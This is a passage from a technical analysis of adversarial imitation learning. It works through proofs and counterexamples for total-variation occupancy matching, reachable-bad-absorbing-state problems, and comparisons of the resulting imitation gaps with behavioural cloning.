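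They observe that BC and the adversarial methods both recover the expert's policy exactly "at optimality". This holds when the minimum is zero, so it doesn't establish what happens with a finite sample. Their experiments suggest that the choice of divergence can matter little in practice. With four demonstrations of a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924, while BC scored −62. They concluded that matching the expert's states mattered more than the direction of the KL divergence. They clipped the estimated log-ratio of the two occupancies to between −10 and 10, so the infinite scores did not arise in training.

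Ke and colleagues associate total variation with DAgger, a method that asks the expert to label the states the learner visits. The association is loose because DAgger minimises an upper bound on the total variation between whole trajectories. They use this association to explain a known failure, in which a learner leaves a racetrack immediately and then imitates the expert perfectly in places where the expert never goes. Total variation penalises this less than the KL divergence from learner to expert does, because the TV objective is at most 2 at any one step, while that KL divergence becomes infinite.

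They also state that different divergences lead to different policies, and test this with one state and three actions. The expert plays a and b half the time each and never plays c. The learner can choose only always a, always b, or a mixture that plays a and b with probability ε each and c otherwise. Minimizing the KL divergence from expert to learner selects the mixture, and minimizing the reverse KL selects a single action. They place JS between the two. Total variation, which they did not include in this test, gives a score of 1 to a single action and 2 − 4ε to the mixture, so minimizing it selects the mixture when ε is above ¼. JS switches at the same value of ε, as does every symmetric f-divergence. An exact match is impossible here because the learner's policies are restricted, not because the sample is small.

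The same choice arises in training language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from demonstrations to learner, which forces the model to cover every kind of demonstrated answer. Minimising the KL divergence from learner to demonstrations instead lets the model imitate some kinds and drop others.

More recent work treats the choice of divergence as a choice of reward function. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose reward functions and kept those that brought the learner's behaviour closest to the expert's. The resulting method outperformed GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL on tasks not used in the search, which suggests that the choice affects training.

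The two accounts of GAIL's reward also differ. With d and c as above, Chirra and colleagues give it as log(1 + c/d), which is zero for an unseen pair, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues give log(c/(c + d)), which is minus infinity for the same pair. Differentiating the JS divergence yields the first formula, up to a constant, and Chirra and colleagues list the second as a separate heuristic. Using the heuristic therefore penalises unseen actions far more heavily than the JS objective requires.

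## Problems where a wrong action leads to a state with no return

In the two-state problem, TV-AIL crosses from L to R because R has less probability than its share of the demonstration counts. A wrong action cannot correct such a shortfall if it leads only to states that the demonstrations never visit and the learner can never leave, so TV-AIL follows the expert in these problems at every step but the last. Xu and colleagues prove this even for states without data, where TV-AIL prefers the expert's action only because of its effect on later steps.

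### Two demonstrations that start in the same state

Their smallest example has two good states, G1 and G2, one bad state, B, and two actions, "expert" and "other". Each episode lasts two steps and starts in G1 or G2 with equal probability. In a good state, "expert" earns a reward of 1 and leads to G1 or G2 with equal probability, while "other" earns nothing and leads to B. In B, both actions earn nothing and lead back to B. The expert always plays "expert" and earns a total reward of 2. We used the same problem earlier to test the squared Euclidean distance.

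Both of the learner's demonstrations start in G1. At step 2, one is in G1 and the other in G2. The learner therefore has data for G2 at step 2 but not at step 1.

Behavioral cloning (BC) plays "expert" wherever it has data and picks an action at random in G2 at step 1. Half of all episodes start in G2, so BC makes a mistake at step 1 with probability 0.25. The mistake loses the reward at both steps, so the gap is 0.25 · 2 = 0.5.

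For TV-AIL, let β be the probability of "expert" in G2 at step 1, and suppose for now that the learner plays "expert" wherever it has data. The table lists every pair that contributes to the score.

| Step | State and action | Demonstrations | Learner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G1, expert | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | G2, expert | 0 | 0.5β | 0.5β |
| 1 | G2, other | 0 | 0.5(1 − β) | 0.5(1 − β) |
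| 2 | G1, expert | 0.5 | 0.25(1 + β) | 0.25(1 − β) |
| 2 | G2, expert | 0.5 | 0.25(1 + β) | 0.25(1 − β) |
| 2 | B, any action | 0 | 0.5(1 − β) | 0.5(1 − β) |

The differences at step 1 add up to 1 for every β, so step 1 alone does not favour either action in G2. The differences at step 2 add up to 1 − β, so the total is 2 − β, which is smallest only at β = 1. TV-AIL therefore plays the expert's action in a state where it has no record of what the expert does, and its gap is zero.

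Any probability that "other" sends to B counts twice at step 2, once as an excess in B, which has no demonstrations, and once as a shortfall in G1 and G2, which have all of them. In a longer episode, it counts twice again at every later step. With H steps and one demonstration in each good state from step 2 on, the score is 1 + (H − 1)(1 − β), while BC's gap grows to H/4.

We can now drop the assumption that the learner plays "expert" wherever it has data. Let x and y be the probabilities of "expert" in G1 and G2 at step 1. At step 2, the learner is in each good state with probability 0.25(x + y), which is at most the demonstrated mass of 0.5. By the rule for one state, it must play "expert" with certainty in any good state it reaches. The score is 2 − x at step 1 and 2 − x − y at step 2, so the total is 4 − 2x − y. This is minimized only at x = y = 1, which is the expert's policy. The estimation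 error for this sample is 1, so the standard bound allows a gap of 2, the expert's entire reward.

The zero gap also depends on the sample at step 2, where the counts happen to equal the true probabilities. If both demonstrations were instead in G1 at step 2, the score would be 2.5 − 0.5β, so β = 1 would still be the only optimum at step 1. But the two actions would tie in G2 at step 2, so an optimal learner could lose up to 0.5 there. BC's gap for this sample would be 0.69.

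### A single demonstration

Suppose there is only one demonstration, and let o be the probability that the learner is in the demonstrated state and plays the demonstrated action at a given step. The demonstration has all its mass on that pair, so the score at that step is (1 − o) + (1 − o) = 2(1 − o). Minimising the total score therefore means maximising the expected number of steps at which the learner's state and action match the demonstration's.

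In an unvisited state, no action can produce an immediate match. The expert's action keeps later matches possible, and a wrong action rules them all out. At the last step there are no later matches, so the learner may play any action in an unvisited state.

Xu and colleagues' test problem has 20 states, 19 of them good. A learner that follows the expert is equally likely to be in any of the good states at every step, so it matches a single demonstration at one step in 19 on average. Over 1,000 steps its score is 2 · 1,000 · 18/19 = 1,894.74, which explains the large estimation error mentioned earlier.

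Suppose the learner plays a wrong action in one unvisited good state. At step 1, this rules out 999 later chances of a match and raises the score by about 5.5. At step 999, it rules out one chance and raises the score by 2/361, or about 0.006. An exactly optimal policy makes neither mistake, but a solver that stops slightly short of the optimum could return a policy that makes the later one.

### The class of problems

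Xu and colleagues call problems of this kind RBAS MDPs, for "reachable bad absorbing states". Their Assumption 1 has five parts:

1. Every state is either good or bad.
2. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and all other actions earn 0. In a bad state, every action earns 0.
3. From any good state and at any step, the expert's action leads to each good state with positive probability.
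4. From a good state, no other action ever leads to a good state.
5. From a bad state, every action leads to a bad state.

The expert's action may differ from one good state to another, and bad states may lead to one another.

The assumption idealises tasks such as the simulated hopping robot, which falls over after a wrong move and earns no more reward. Xu and colleagues also mention Pong and Breakout, where a wrong move can end the game. Parts 3 and 4 are much stricter than what holds in these tasks. The robot cannot reach every upright pose from every other in one step, and many moves besides the expert's keep it upright. The earlier argument about several good actions relaxes part 4, and we show below that part 3 can also be weakened.

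### What an optimal policy must do at each step

Xu and colleagues prove their main result with two lemmas. Lemma 1 is that at every step an optimal policy gives the expert's action positive probability in at least one good state. If a policy failed to do this, then at the first step where it failed, the learner's state–action pairs would not overlap with the demonstrations, and the learner would be in a bad state at every later step. The score would be 2, the largest possible value, at that step and all later ones. Switching to the expert's action at the first failing step would create some overlap and lower the score there without raising any later score above 2, so the policy could not have been optimal.

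The same argument works if we count only good states that the learner reaches. Combined with part 3, it shows that an optimal policy reaches every good state with positive probability from step 2 on.

By Lemma 2, an optimal policy at the last step gives the expert's action positive probability in every state the demonstrations visit. Such a state has m > 0 by Lemma 1 and c > 0 because the demonstrations visit it. By the rule for one state, the expert's action therefore has probability at least min(1, c/m).

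Proposition 1 is the main result. Given at least one demonstration, every optimal policy plays the expert's action with probability 1, and all other actions with probability zero, in every good state at every step before the last. This holds even in states that the demonstrations never visit. But at the last step, a range of action probabilities is optimal in a state that the demonstrations under-represent.

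### The proof

A later occupancy is a product of probabilities from several steps, so the score need not be convex in the policy. Xu and colleagues give an example with two steps and one demonstration. The learner plays the demonstrated action with probability x at step 1, and with probability y in the state that action leads to. The score is 2(1 − x) + 2(1 − xy), which is non-convex because of the term xy. Without convexity, a policy that no small change improves may not be optimal. Their proof avoids this difficulty by working backwards from step H − 1, one step at a time.

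Take any optimal policy and a step h before the last, and suppose the policy follows the expert in good states at steps h + 1 to H − 1. For h = H − 1 there are no such steps, so the argument can start there. We hold the policy fixed at every step except h. Since the whole policy is optimal, its choices at step h must be among those that minimise the score.

Let m_j be the learner's probability of being in good state j at step h, and x_j the probability that it plays the expert's action there. By the rule for one state, always playing the expert's action in the good states (every x_j = 1) minimizes the score at step h, although other values may tie.

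At a later step, let c_i be the demonstrated mass of a visited state i, and o_i the learner's occupancy of that state with the expert's action. The demonstrations have all their mass on these pairs. On any other pair, the learner's contribution to the score is exactly the probability it puts there. The score at the later step is therefore

Σ_i |c_i − o_i| + 1 − Σ_i o_i

Only the expert's action keeps the learner among the good states, so each o_i is a weighted sum of the x_j. We write o_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j. The weight a_ij is m_j times the probability that a learner who plays the expert's action in state j at step h will later be in state i and play the expert's action there. With d_j = Σ_i a_ij, and leaving out the constant 1, the score becomes

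f(x) = Σ_i |c_i − Σ_j a_ij x_j| − Σ_j d_j x_j

This is the problem in Lemma 10. The lemma assumes that every a_ij is positive, that each d_j is the sum of its column, and that the c_i add up to at least as much as all the a_ij together. It states that f then has only one minimum with every x_j between 0 and 1, namely the point where they all equal 1. The proof takes a point with some x_k below 1 and raises x_k to 1:

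1. The second sum in f grows by d_k(1 − x_k), which lowers f by that amount.
2. Each absolute value rises by at most a_ik(1 − x_k). Together they rise by at most d_k(1 − x_k), so f cannot increase.
3. For f to stay the same, every absolute value would have to rise by its full amount. This requires Σ_j a_ij x_j ≥ c_i for every i before the change.
4. Adding up these inequalities gives Σ_i c_i ≤ Σ_i Σ_j a_ij x_j. The right side is smaller than Σ_i Σ_j a_ij, because x_k is below 1 and every a_ij is positive. The c_i would then add up to less than the a_ij, which contradicts the assumption.

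So f falls whenever we raise an x_k that is below 1, and no other point can be a minimum.

The conditions of Lemma 10 hold at every later step. By Lemma 1 and part 3, the learner reaches every good state from step 2 on, and the expert's action can lead from there to every visited state. By Lemma 2, the learner plays the expert's action with positive probability in visited states at the last step. Every a_ij is therefore positive. The c_i sum to 1 because all the demonstrations are in good states, and the a_ij sum to at most 1 because they are parts of the learner's total probability. In the example with G1 and G2, each c_i is 0.5 and each a_ij is 0.25, so f = 1 − x − y.

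The expert's choice is thus one of the minimisers at step h and the only minimiser at every later step, so it is the only choice that minimises the sum. This proves the result for step h, and the proof then continues with step h − 1. The best actions at the last step may depend on earlier choices, but this does not affect the proof, because an optimal policy must be optimal at step h when all the other steps stay fixed.

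The argument does not cover step H because no step follows it, so only the rule for one state applies there. The learner has followed the expert up to this point, so its probability m of being in a state is the expert's true probability. The rule therefore forces the expert's action only in states whose share of the demonstrations at that step is at least m.

### An imitation gap that does not grow with the horizon

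Theorem 4 follows from Proposition 1. The learner and the expert act identically in good states before the last step, so they collect the same reward up to then and reach each state at step H with the same probability. Their total rewards can therefore differ only in the last step, by at most 1, the largest reward for a single step.

For larger samples, Xu and colleagues apply the standard argument to the last step alone, which limits the gap to twice the estimation error at that step. They then use a result from Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss*. It states that the frequencies in n samples from a distribution over k outcomes have an expected summed difference from the true probabilities of at most √((k − 1)/n). The expected gap is therefore at most

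min(1, 2√((|S| − 1)/N))

which is of order min(1, √(|S|/N)) for every H. The standard bound for the whole episode is H times larger.

The rule for one state gives a smaller constant than the original bound. At the last step, the learner loses at most m − c in a state where c is below m, and nothing elsewhere. These shortfalls add up to half the estimation error at that step. With G good states and N demonstrations, the expected gap is therefore at most ½√((G − 1)/N). For 19 good states and 100 demonstrations, this bound is 0.21, while the original is 0.87.

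If the learner always breaks ties in the worst way, its gap equals half the estimation error and therefore does shrink at the rate 1/√N. Han and colleagues note that for large samples from the least favourable distribution, the expected summed difference approaches √(2(k − 1)/(πn)), about 80% of their bound.

BC does much worse in the test problem with 19 good states. One demonstration shows the right action in only one good state per step, so BC picks randomly between two actions in the other 18. It therefore avoids a mistake with probability 1/19 + ½ · 18/19 = 10/19 at each step. Its expected reward is the sum of the powers of 10/19, which approaches 10/9, or about 1.11, as the episode gets longer. The measured gaps of 98.89 for 100 steps and 1,998.88 for 2,000 agree with this calculation.

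TV-AIL's measured gap rose only from 0.69 to 0.71 over the same range. An exact optimum could lose from 0 to 18/19 (about 0.95), depending on how it breaks ties in the unvisited states at the last step.

Other methods that use only the demonstrations also do badly in some RBAS MDPs. Rajaraman and colleagues proved a lower bound for such methods using a problem that satisfies Assumption 1. It has one bad state and |S| − 1 good ones. Each good state except one has probability 1/(N + 1), the remaining good state has the rest of the probability, and the expert's action always draws the next state from this distribution. The probability that all N demonstrations miss a given rare state at a given step is at least 1/e, or about 0.37.

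According to Swamy and colleagues, the difficulty arises because such a learner has no information, in an unvisited state, about which action the expert would choose or where each action leads. TV-AIL also lacks data on the expert's choice there, but it has access to the transitions, so it can determine which action keeps it among states that the demonstrations visit.

Suppose this problem has 20 states, two actions and 1,000 steps, and the learner has 99 demonstrations. At each step, BC has about a 0.067 chance of being in a state without data, where it picks the wrong action half the time. It collects an average reward of about 29 out of 1,000. An exact TV-AIL optimum loses at most about 0.08 on average.

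BC's bound falls as 1/N and TV-AIL's as 1/√N, so BC has the better bound once the number of demonstrations N exceeds roughly |S|H⁴. For 20 states and 1,000 steps, that is about 2 × 10¹³ demonstrations. TV-AIL's disadvantage comes entirely from ties at the last step, which small changes to the method can remove.

Theorem 4 is also consistent with the lower bound of order |S|H/N that Rajaraman and colleagues prove for learners that know the transitions, because that bound comes from a problem outside the RBAS class. For instance, if all actions in a state have the same transitions, later steps give no information about which action to choose earlier, and TV-AIL's gap can grow in proportion to H.

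### What each condition does

The proof relies on some conditions that Assumption 1 does not state. The table lists all of them with their role.

| Condition | Role |
|---|---|
| The expert's action earns 1 in good states, and everything else earns 0 (part 2) | Converts the result about the policy into an imitation gap |
| The expert's action can lead to every good state (part 3) | Makes the weights a_ij positive, so that the minimum is unique |
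| Other actions never lead from a good state to a good state (part 4) | Ensures that wrong actions cannot help to match the counts at the next step |
| Bad states lead only to bad states (part 5) | Ensures the same for all later steps |
| No episode starts in a bad state, and the expert's action never leads to one (implicit) | Gives the demonstrations a total mass of 1 in good states |
| Every good state has positive starting probability (implicit) | Makes m_j positive at step 1 |
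| There is at least one demonstration | Gives the learner counts to match |

Proposition 1 can fail if the expert sometimes ends up in a bad state. One example has a good state G, a bad state B and three steps, starting in G. The expert's action keeps the agent in G with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to B, and the other action always leads to B. This problem satisfies all five parts of Assumption 1.

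Suppose the only demonstration moves to B after step 1, which happens half the time. The optimal learner plays the expert's action at step 1. If it is still in G at step 2, it plays the other action with certainty, because this takes it to B, where the demonstration is at step 3. The learner's expected reward is 1, while the expert's is 1.75.

The condition on starting probabilities matters less. If no episode starts in a particular good state, the learner's action there at step 1 has no effect on any occupancy, so every action there is optimal. Proposition 1 is false for that state at step 1, but Theorem 4 still holds because the learner is never in that state at step 1.

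Part 4 excludes the original two-state problem, because crossing there is a wrong action that leads to a state the demonstrations visit. Without part 5, the learner could make the same correction by a detour. Suppose four of ten demonstrations start in L, and the wrong action in L leads to a bad state for one step and then to R. The learner can send 0.1 of its probability from L through the bad state, which leaves the score unchanged at steps 1 and 2 and lowers it by 0.2 at every later step. Part 3 requires the expert's action to have some chance of switching between L and R, but these figures barely change if that chance is small enough.

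Without part 3, a wrong action can get the same score as the expert's. Suppose the expert's action in G1 and G2 always keeps the learner where it is, and all the demonstrations start in G1. A learner that starts in G2 can never reach G1. It adds the same amount to the score whether it stays in G2 or falls into B, because neither state has any data. An optimal policy may therefore play the wrong action in G2 at step 1, which lowers expected reward by 0.5 at every step, or H/2 in total.

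Even a small chance of moving between the good states breaks the tie. In a two-step problem where the expert's action switches state with probability q and both demonstrations stay in G1, playing "expert" in G2 at step 1 lowers the score by q compared with playing "other". If q is tiny, the wrong policy is still almost optimal.

We can weaken Part 3 without losing the main conclusion. Suppose an optimal policy sometimes plays a wrong action in a good state at step h. As in the earlier argument about several good actions, we can take a small probability away from that action and make this probability follow the expert for the rest of the episode, without raising the score at any step.

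Before the change, the learner's total probability on the demonstrated pairs was below 1 at every later step, so at each of those steps at least one pair had less probability than its frequency in the demonstrations. If the redirected probability reaches such a pair, the score falls, so the original policy was not optimal.

Therefore, if for some fixed k the expert can get from any good state to any other in exactly k steps, TV-AIL follows the expert at every step up to H − k, and its gap is at most k for any horizon. Part 3 is the case k = 1.

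## A problem where the optimum gives the demonstrated action zero probability

In an RBAS problem, a wrong action never brings the learner closer to the demonstrated counts. In other problems it can, and TV-AIL may then assign zero probability to an action that appears in every demonstration. This can happen even in a problem with a single decision.

Every episode begins in the state Start, which has two actions. The expert's action leads to L or R with probability 0.5 each, and the other action always leads to L. Both L and R are absorbing, so the agent stays there until the episode ends and has no more choices to make.

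### One demonstration that went to L

Suppose the learner has one demonstration, in which the expert's action happened to lead to L. Let x be the probability that the learner plays the expert's action in Start.

| Step | State and action | Demonstration | Learner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, expert | 1 | x | 1 − x |
| 1 | Start, other | 0 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Each later step | L | 1 | 1 − x/2 | x/2 |
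| Each later step | R | 0 | x/2 | x/2 |

Step 1 contributes 2(1 − x), and each of the H − 1 later steps contributes x. The TV objective is therefore

2(1 − x) + (H − 1)x = 2 + (H − 3)x

With H = 2 steps, the score has its only minimum at x = 1. With H = 3, every x gives the same score. For any H above 3, the only minimum is at x = 0, so TV-AIL never plays the demonstrated action. With H = 10, for example, the score is 2 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1.

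If the reward is 1 per step in R and 0 in L, the expert earns 4.5 on average over ten steps. BC earns the same, because it copies the expert's action in Start. The TV-AIL optimum never reaches R, so it earns 0.

One coin toss decides where the demonstration spends steps 2 to 10. A learner that plays the expert's action goes to R half the time, which adds 1 to the score at each of those nine steps, for a total of 9. Playing the wrong action adds only 2, all at step 1, because it guarantees the outcome that the demonstration got by chance. The optimal policy therefore gives the expert's action zero probability.

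This depends on L and R being permanent. If both instead led to an even mix of L and R at every step, the choice in Start would affect only steps 1 and 2. The expert's action would lower the loss by 2 at step 1 and raise it by 1 at step 2, so TV-AIL would play it for every H.

### More demonstrations

With N demonstrations, of which k went to R, the objective becomes

2(1 − x) + (H − 1)·|x − 2k/N|

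Below x = 2k/N, both terms fall as x rises. Above it, the first falls at a rate of 2 and the second rises at a rate of H − 1. For H above 3, the only minimum is therefore at

x = min(1, 2k/N)

The table shows some outcomes for ten demonstrations and ten steps, again with a reward of 1 per step in R.

| Demonstrations that went to R | Chance of this sample | Optimal x | Score at the optimum | Score of the expert's policy | Learner's reward |
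|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.246 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 0.117 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

When four of the ten went to R, the learner plays the wrong action a fifth of the time. It then reaches R with probability 0.4, so later steps add nothing to the score after step 1. When seven went to R, the learner would have to reach R more often than the expert does, which is impossible with either action. The errors therefore don't cancel across samples. Averaged over all samples of ten, the learner earns 0.55 less than the expert. For large N the average gap is about 0.2·(H − 1)/√N, while BC has no gap for any N.

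The optimum is exactly zero only if no demonstration went to R, which has probability 2^(−N) because the coin is fair. If the expert's action instead leads to R with probability p, the same calculation gives an optimum of min(1, k/(pN)) whenever p(H − 1) is above 1, and the probability that no demonstration goes to R is (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1 and ten demonstrations, this is 0.35. In a 100-step episode, the learner then has about a one-in-three chance of receiving a sample in which all ten demonstrations show the same action and the unique optimum never plays it. After such a sample the learner earns nothing, while the expert earns 9.9 on average.

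### How far later steps can outweigh the current one

We can work out how close to the end of an episode this can happen. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner reaches some state at step h. In that state, the learner plays an unseen action and gives the demonstrated action less occupancy than it has in the demonstrations. We move a small amount of occupancy, δ, from the unseen action to the demonstrated one and leave the policy unchanged everywhere else.

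1. At step h, the unseen action's excess and the demonstrated action's shortfall each shrink by δ. The score falls by 2δ.
2. At each later step, the moved probability may leave some state–action pairs and arrive at others. This changes the differences by at most δ on each side, so the score rises by at most 2δ.
3. There are H − h later steps, so the total score changes by at most 2δ(H − h − 1).

At the last step the change is −2δ, so the demonstrated action must have positive probability, as follows from the rule for one state. At step H − 1 the change is at most zero, so some optimal policy gives the demonstrated action positive probability, but others may not. At step H − 2 and earlier, the change can be positive.

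These limits cannot be improved, even when every transition is deterministic. Suppose episodes start in A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In A, the expert's action leads to R and the other action leads to L. B always leads to R, C always leads to L, and both R and L are absorbing. The learner has two demonstrations, one starting in A and one in C, which happens with probability 8%. From step 2 on, half the demonstrations are in R, but starts in B alone put 0.6 of the learner's probability there. Let x be the probability that the learner plays the expert's action in A. With two steps, the score is 1.8 for every x, so x = 0 ties with every other value. With three steps, the score is 2 + 0.4x, so x = 0 is the only optimum.

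The bound of 2δ per later step applies when the two actions lead to entirely different states. In general, the bound at step t is 2δ·T_t, where T_t is the total-variation distance (with the factor of one-half) between the learner's state–action distributions at step t after taking one action or the other. A demonstrated action can have zero probability at an optimum only if, for each unseen action that replaces it, these distances add up to at least 1 over the remaining steps. In the problem with Start, each distance is p, so the sum is p(H − 1), and the optimum changes exactly where this sum equals 1.

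### The RBAS condition that fails

The expert sometimes goes to L, so L has to count as a good state. The other action also leads there, which violates part 4 of Assumption 1: no wrong action may lead from a good state to a good state. Part 3 fails as well, because L and R never lead to each other, but it is not responsible for the result. To check this, suppose the other action leads to a bad absorbing state instead of L. The score with one demonstration becomes

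2(1 − x) + (H − 1)(2 − x)

This falls as x rises, so the optimum is x = 1 for every H, although L and R still never lead to each other.

### The same sample under other objectives

Of the objectives compared earlier, only total variation has its optimum at exactly zero. With H = 10 steps and one demonstration, which went to L, the squared Euclidean distance is smallest at x = 4/(H + 3), or about 0.31, the KL divergence from data to learner at x = 2/H = 0.2, and the JS divergence at about x = 0.04. The KL divergence from learner to data is infinite for every x, because the learner always reaches some pair that the demonstration lacks.

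All the finite optima are well below 1 and approach zero as the episode gets longer, so the other objectives share the underlying problem. Their optima stay above zero only because, when x is near zero, adding a little probability helps more at step 1 than it hurts at later steps.

### A rare state in which the zero persists

In the problem with Start, the optimal policy becomes exponentially unlikely to give the demonstrated action zero probability as demonstrations accumulate. This is not true of the two-state problem mentioned earlier, which Swamy and colleagues use for their lower bound.

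Episodes start in state 2 with probability 1/√N and in state 1 otherwise. The expert's action leads to each state with probability 0.5. In state 1, the other action does the same, but in state 2 it keeps the learner in state 2. From step 2 on, both states are absorbing, and state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step. State 2 at step 1 therefore corresponds to Start, except that few episodes begin there.

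Let q be the probability that the learner plays the expert's action in state 2 at step 1. As q rises, the score at step 1 falls at a rate of at most 2/√N. If the demonstrations contain enough extra visits to state 2 at step 2, the score over the later steps rises at a rate of (H − 1)/√N. For H of at least 4, the second rate is then larger, so q = 0 is the only optimum. Swamy and colleagues give the resulting gap as H/(2√N). Since their reward is zero at step 1, the exact figure is (H − 1)/(2√N).

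This provably happens with at least a constant probability, but the proof uses only extremely rare samples. It requires the share of demonstrations in state 2 at step 2 to exceed one-half by at least 2/√N, which is four standard deviations and has a chance of about 3 in 100,000. An excess of 1/(2√N), one standard deviation, is enough to make q = 0 the only optimum, and it occurs in about 16% of samples. For a smaller excess e, the optimum is q = 1 − 2e√N. Averaged over all samples, the gap is about 0.16·(H − 1)/√N.

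The 16% does not shrink as N grows, because the problem changes with N. The rare state's probability and the sampling noise at step 2 both shrink as 1/√N, so the noise remains large enough to outweigh everything the learner does in that state. With 10,000 demonstrations, about 100 start in state 2 and all of them show the expert's action, yet in roughly one sample in six the optimum never plays that action.

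BC makes a mistake only if no demonstration starts in state 2. For 100 demonstrations, the chance of this is about 0.00003.

The learner also has enough information to avoid this loss. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) prove that when the learner knows the transitions, as TV-AIL does, the best achievable gap in two-state problems is of order H/N, up to logarithmic factors. Matching the raw counts gives H/√N in the worst case, which is much larger when there are many demonstrations. With three or more states, no method can guarantee a gap better than order H^(3/2)/N, but this still falls faster in N than the rate for plain matching.

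### Losing to behavioural cloning through ties

Matching can also do worse than BC without dropping a demonstrated action. Xu, Li and colleagues tested this on a problem they call Standard Imitation in *On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond* (2021), which the 2022 analysis of TV-AIL grew out of. In Standard Imitation, every state is absorbing whatever the learner does, episodes start in each state with equal probability, and only the expert's action earns a reward of 1.

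They ran three matching methods (Abbeel and Ng's, Syed and Schapire's, and the later online apprenticeship learning, or OAL) and plotted the gap against the number of demonstrations on logarithmic scales. All three had a slope of about −1/2, so quadrupling the demonstrations halves the gap. BC's gap fell much faster. Both results agree with the worst-case bounds, which fall as 1/√N for matching and as 1/N for BC.

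BC improves quickly in this problem because it errs only in states that no demonstration visits. With 20 states, two actions and 100 demonstrations, its expected loss is about 0.003 per step. That experiment did not include TV-AIL, which again has ties among optimal policies in states that the demonstrations under-represent. TV-AIL loses about 0.17 per step if the learner always breaks these ties in the worst way, and about 0.09 if it picks uniformly among the optimal policies.

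Xu and colleagues (2022) turn this into a lower bound for TV-AIL, using problems in which every state is absorbing and all actions have the same transitions. If the learner picks uniformly among the optimal policies, its expected gap in the worst such problem is at least of order min(H, H√(|S|/N)). This lower bound matches the standard upper bound, but it depends on how the learner breaks ties. The lower bound of Swamy and colleagues doesn't depend on tie-breaking, because the harmful choice in their problem is the unique optimum.

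The method of Abbeel and Ng loses in Standard Imitation even when there are no ties, because minimizing the Euclidean distance always assigns part of a surplus to wrong actions.

Standard Imitation is not BC's worst case. Every state is absorbing, so a mistake loses one step's reward and has no later effect, and every method's gap grew in proportion to H. Xu and colleagues saw BC's gap grow quadratically in H only in their second problem, Reset Cliff, which is an RBAS problem. The matching methods did better than BC there, and their gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N.

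Swamy and colleagues conclude that training both methods and keeping the better policy is still statistically suboptimal. They use a fair coin to choose between a problem that is hard for BC and their own problem. With constant probability, each method then has a gap on the order of its own worst case. Their replay estimation method instead changes the estimate of the expert's occupancy that the learner tries to match.

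### Discounted objectives with one policy for all steps

Many imitation learners, GAIL among them, discount later steps instead of ending the episode at a fixed horizon, and use a stationary policy, which has the same action probabilities at every step. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the occupancy is

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(state s and action a at time t)

where time starts at 0. The objective compares a single occupancy for the whole episode with the demonstrations, instead of one for each step.

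The problem with Start carries over directly, because the learner is in Start only once. With one endless demonstration that went to L, the score is

2(1 − γ)(1 − x) + γx = 2(1 − γ) + (3γ − 2)x

The optimum is x = 0 when γ is above 2/3. A discount factor of γ corresponds to an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 2/3 again puts the threshold at three steps.

The general limit needs a separate argument because the m in the rule for one state is no longer fixed. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities each time the learner returns to a state, so changing the action there changes how often the learner returns to it.

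For example, let G be a starting state and T an absorbing one. In G, the expert's action returns to G or leads to T with equal probability, and the other action always leads to T. One demonstration leaves G immediately, so its occupancy is 1 − γ for the expert's action in G and γ for T. If the learner plays the expert's action with probability x, its occupancy of G is

m(x) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γx/2)

For γ = 0.9, this rises from 0.10 at x = 0 to 0.18 at x = 1, while the demonstration has 0.10. Raising x therefore helps match the action but also brings the learner back to G too often. The only optimum is x = 2/(2 + γ), or about 0.69, with a score of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the expert's own policy.

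A learner with separate probabilities for each step would play the expert's action with certainty at step 1 and, if it were still in G at step 2, take the other action to reach T.

A weaker version of the general limit does hold. Suppose we raise the demonstrated action's probability in a state by a small amount ε, at the expense of an unseen action. Let m′ be the state's occupancy after the change and δ = ε·m′. The difference between the new and old occupancies has two parts. One moves δ from the unseen action to the demonstrated one, and the other contains all the effects on later visits, including returns to the same state. The first part lowers the score by 2δ while the demonstrated action is still short of its mass. The absolute changes in the second part add up to at most 2δ·γ/(1 − γ), so the total score changes by at most

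−2δ + 2δ·γ/(1 − γ)

This is negative for γ below 1/2, so an optimal stationary policy gives the demonstrated action positive probability in every visited state. At γ = 1/2, an optimal policy can still do this, but it is no longer guaranteed to. This value gives an effective horizon of two steps and corresponds to step H − 1 in the episodic problem. Discount factors in practice are usually 0.9 or higher, where the argument gives no guarantee.

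Rajaraman and colleagues expect their analysis to give similar results in the discounted setting. They note that the existing finite-sample bound for GAIL in that setting falls as 1/√N, compared with 1/N for BC. Both remarks concern rates for the total gap and do not establish which actions the optimal stationary policy plays in a given state.

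## Changes to the method that fix the undetermined choices

Some changes to TV-AIL break ties between optimal policies. Others stop the learner from fitting chance variation in the counts, since that variation can make a wrong action the only optimal one.

### The last step

On RBAS problems, TV-AIL leaves only the last step undetermined. Xu and colleagues (2022) suggest two repairs.

The first change adds a terminal loss, which compares the learner's and the demonstrations' distributions over the states reached after the last action. The demonstrations must record that state. Step H is then no longer the last step in the loss, so the proof for earlier steps applies to it too. The optimal policy follows the expert at all H steps, and the gap is zero even with a single demonstration.

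In the earlier problem with good states G1 and G2, the two actions tied in G2 at step 2 when both demonstrations were in G1 at that step. Let z be the probability that the policy plays "expert" in G2 at step 2. If the demonstrations then end in different good states, the terminal loss is 1 − z. If they end in the same one, it is 1.5 − 0.5z. Both losses are smallest only at z = 1, where the policy always plays "expert" in that state.

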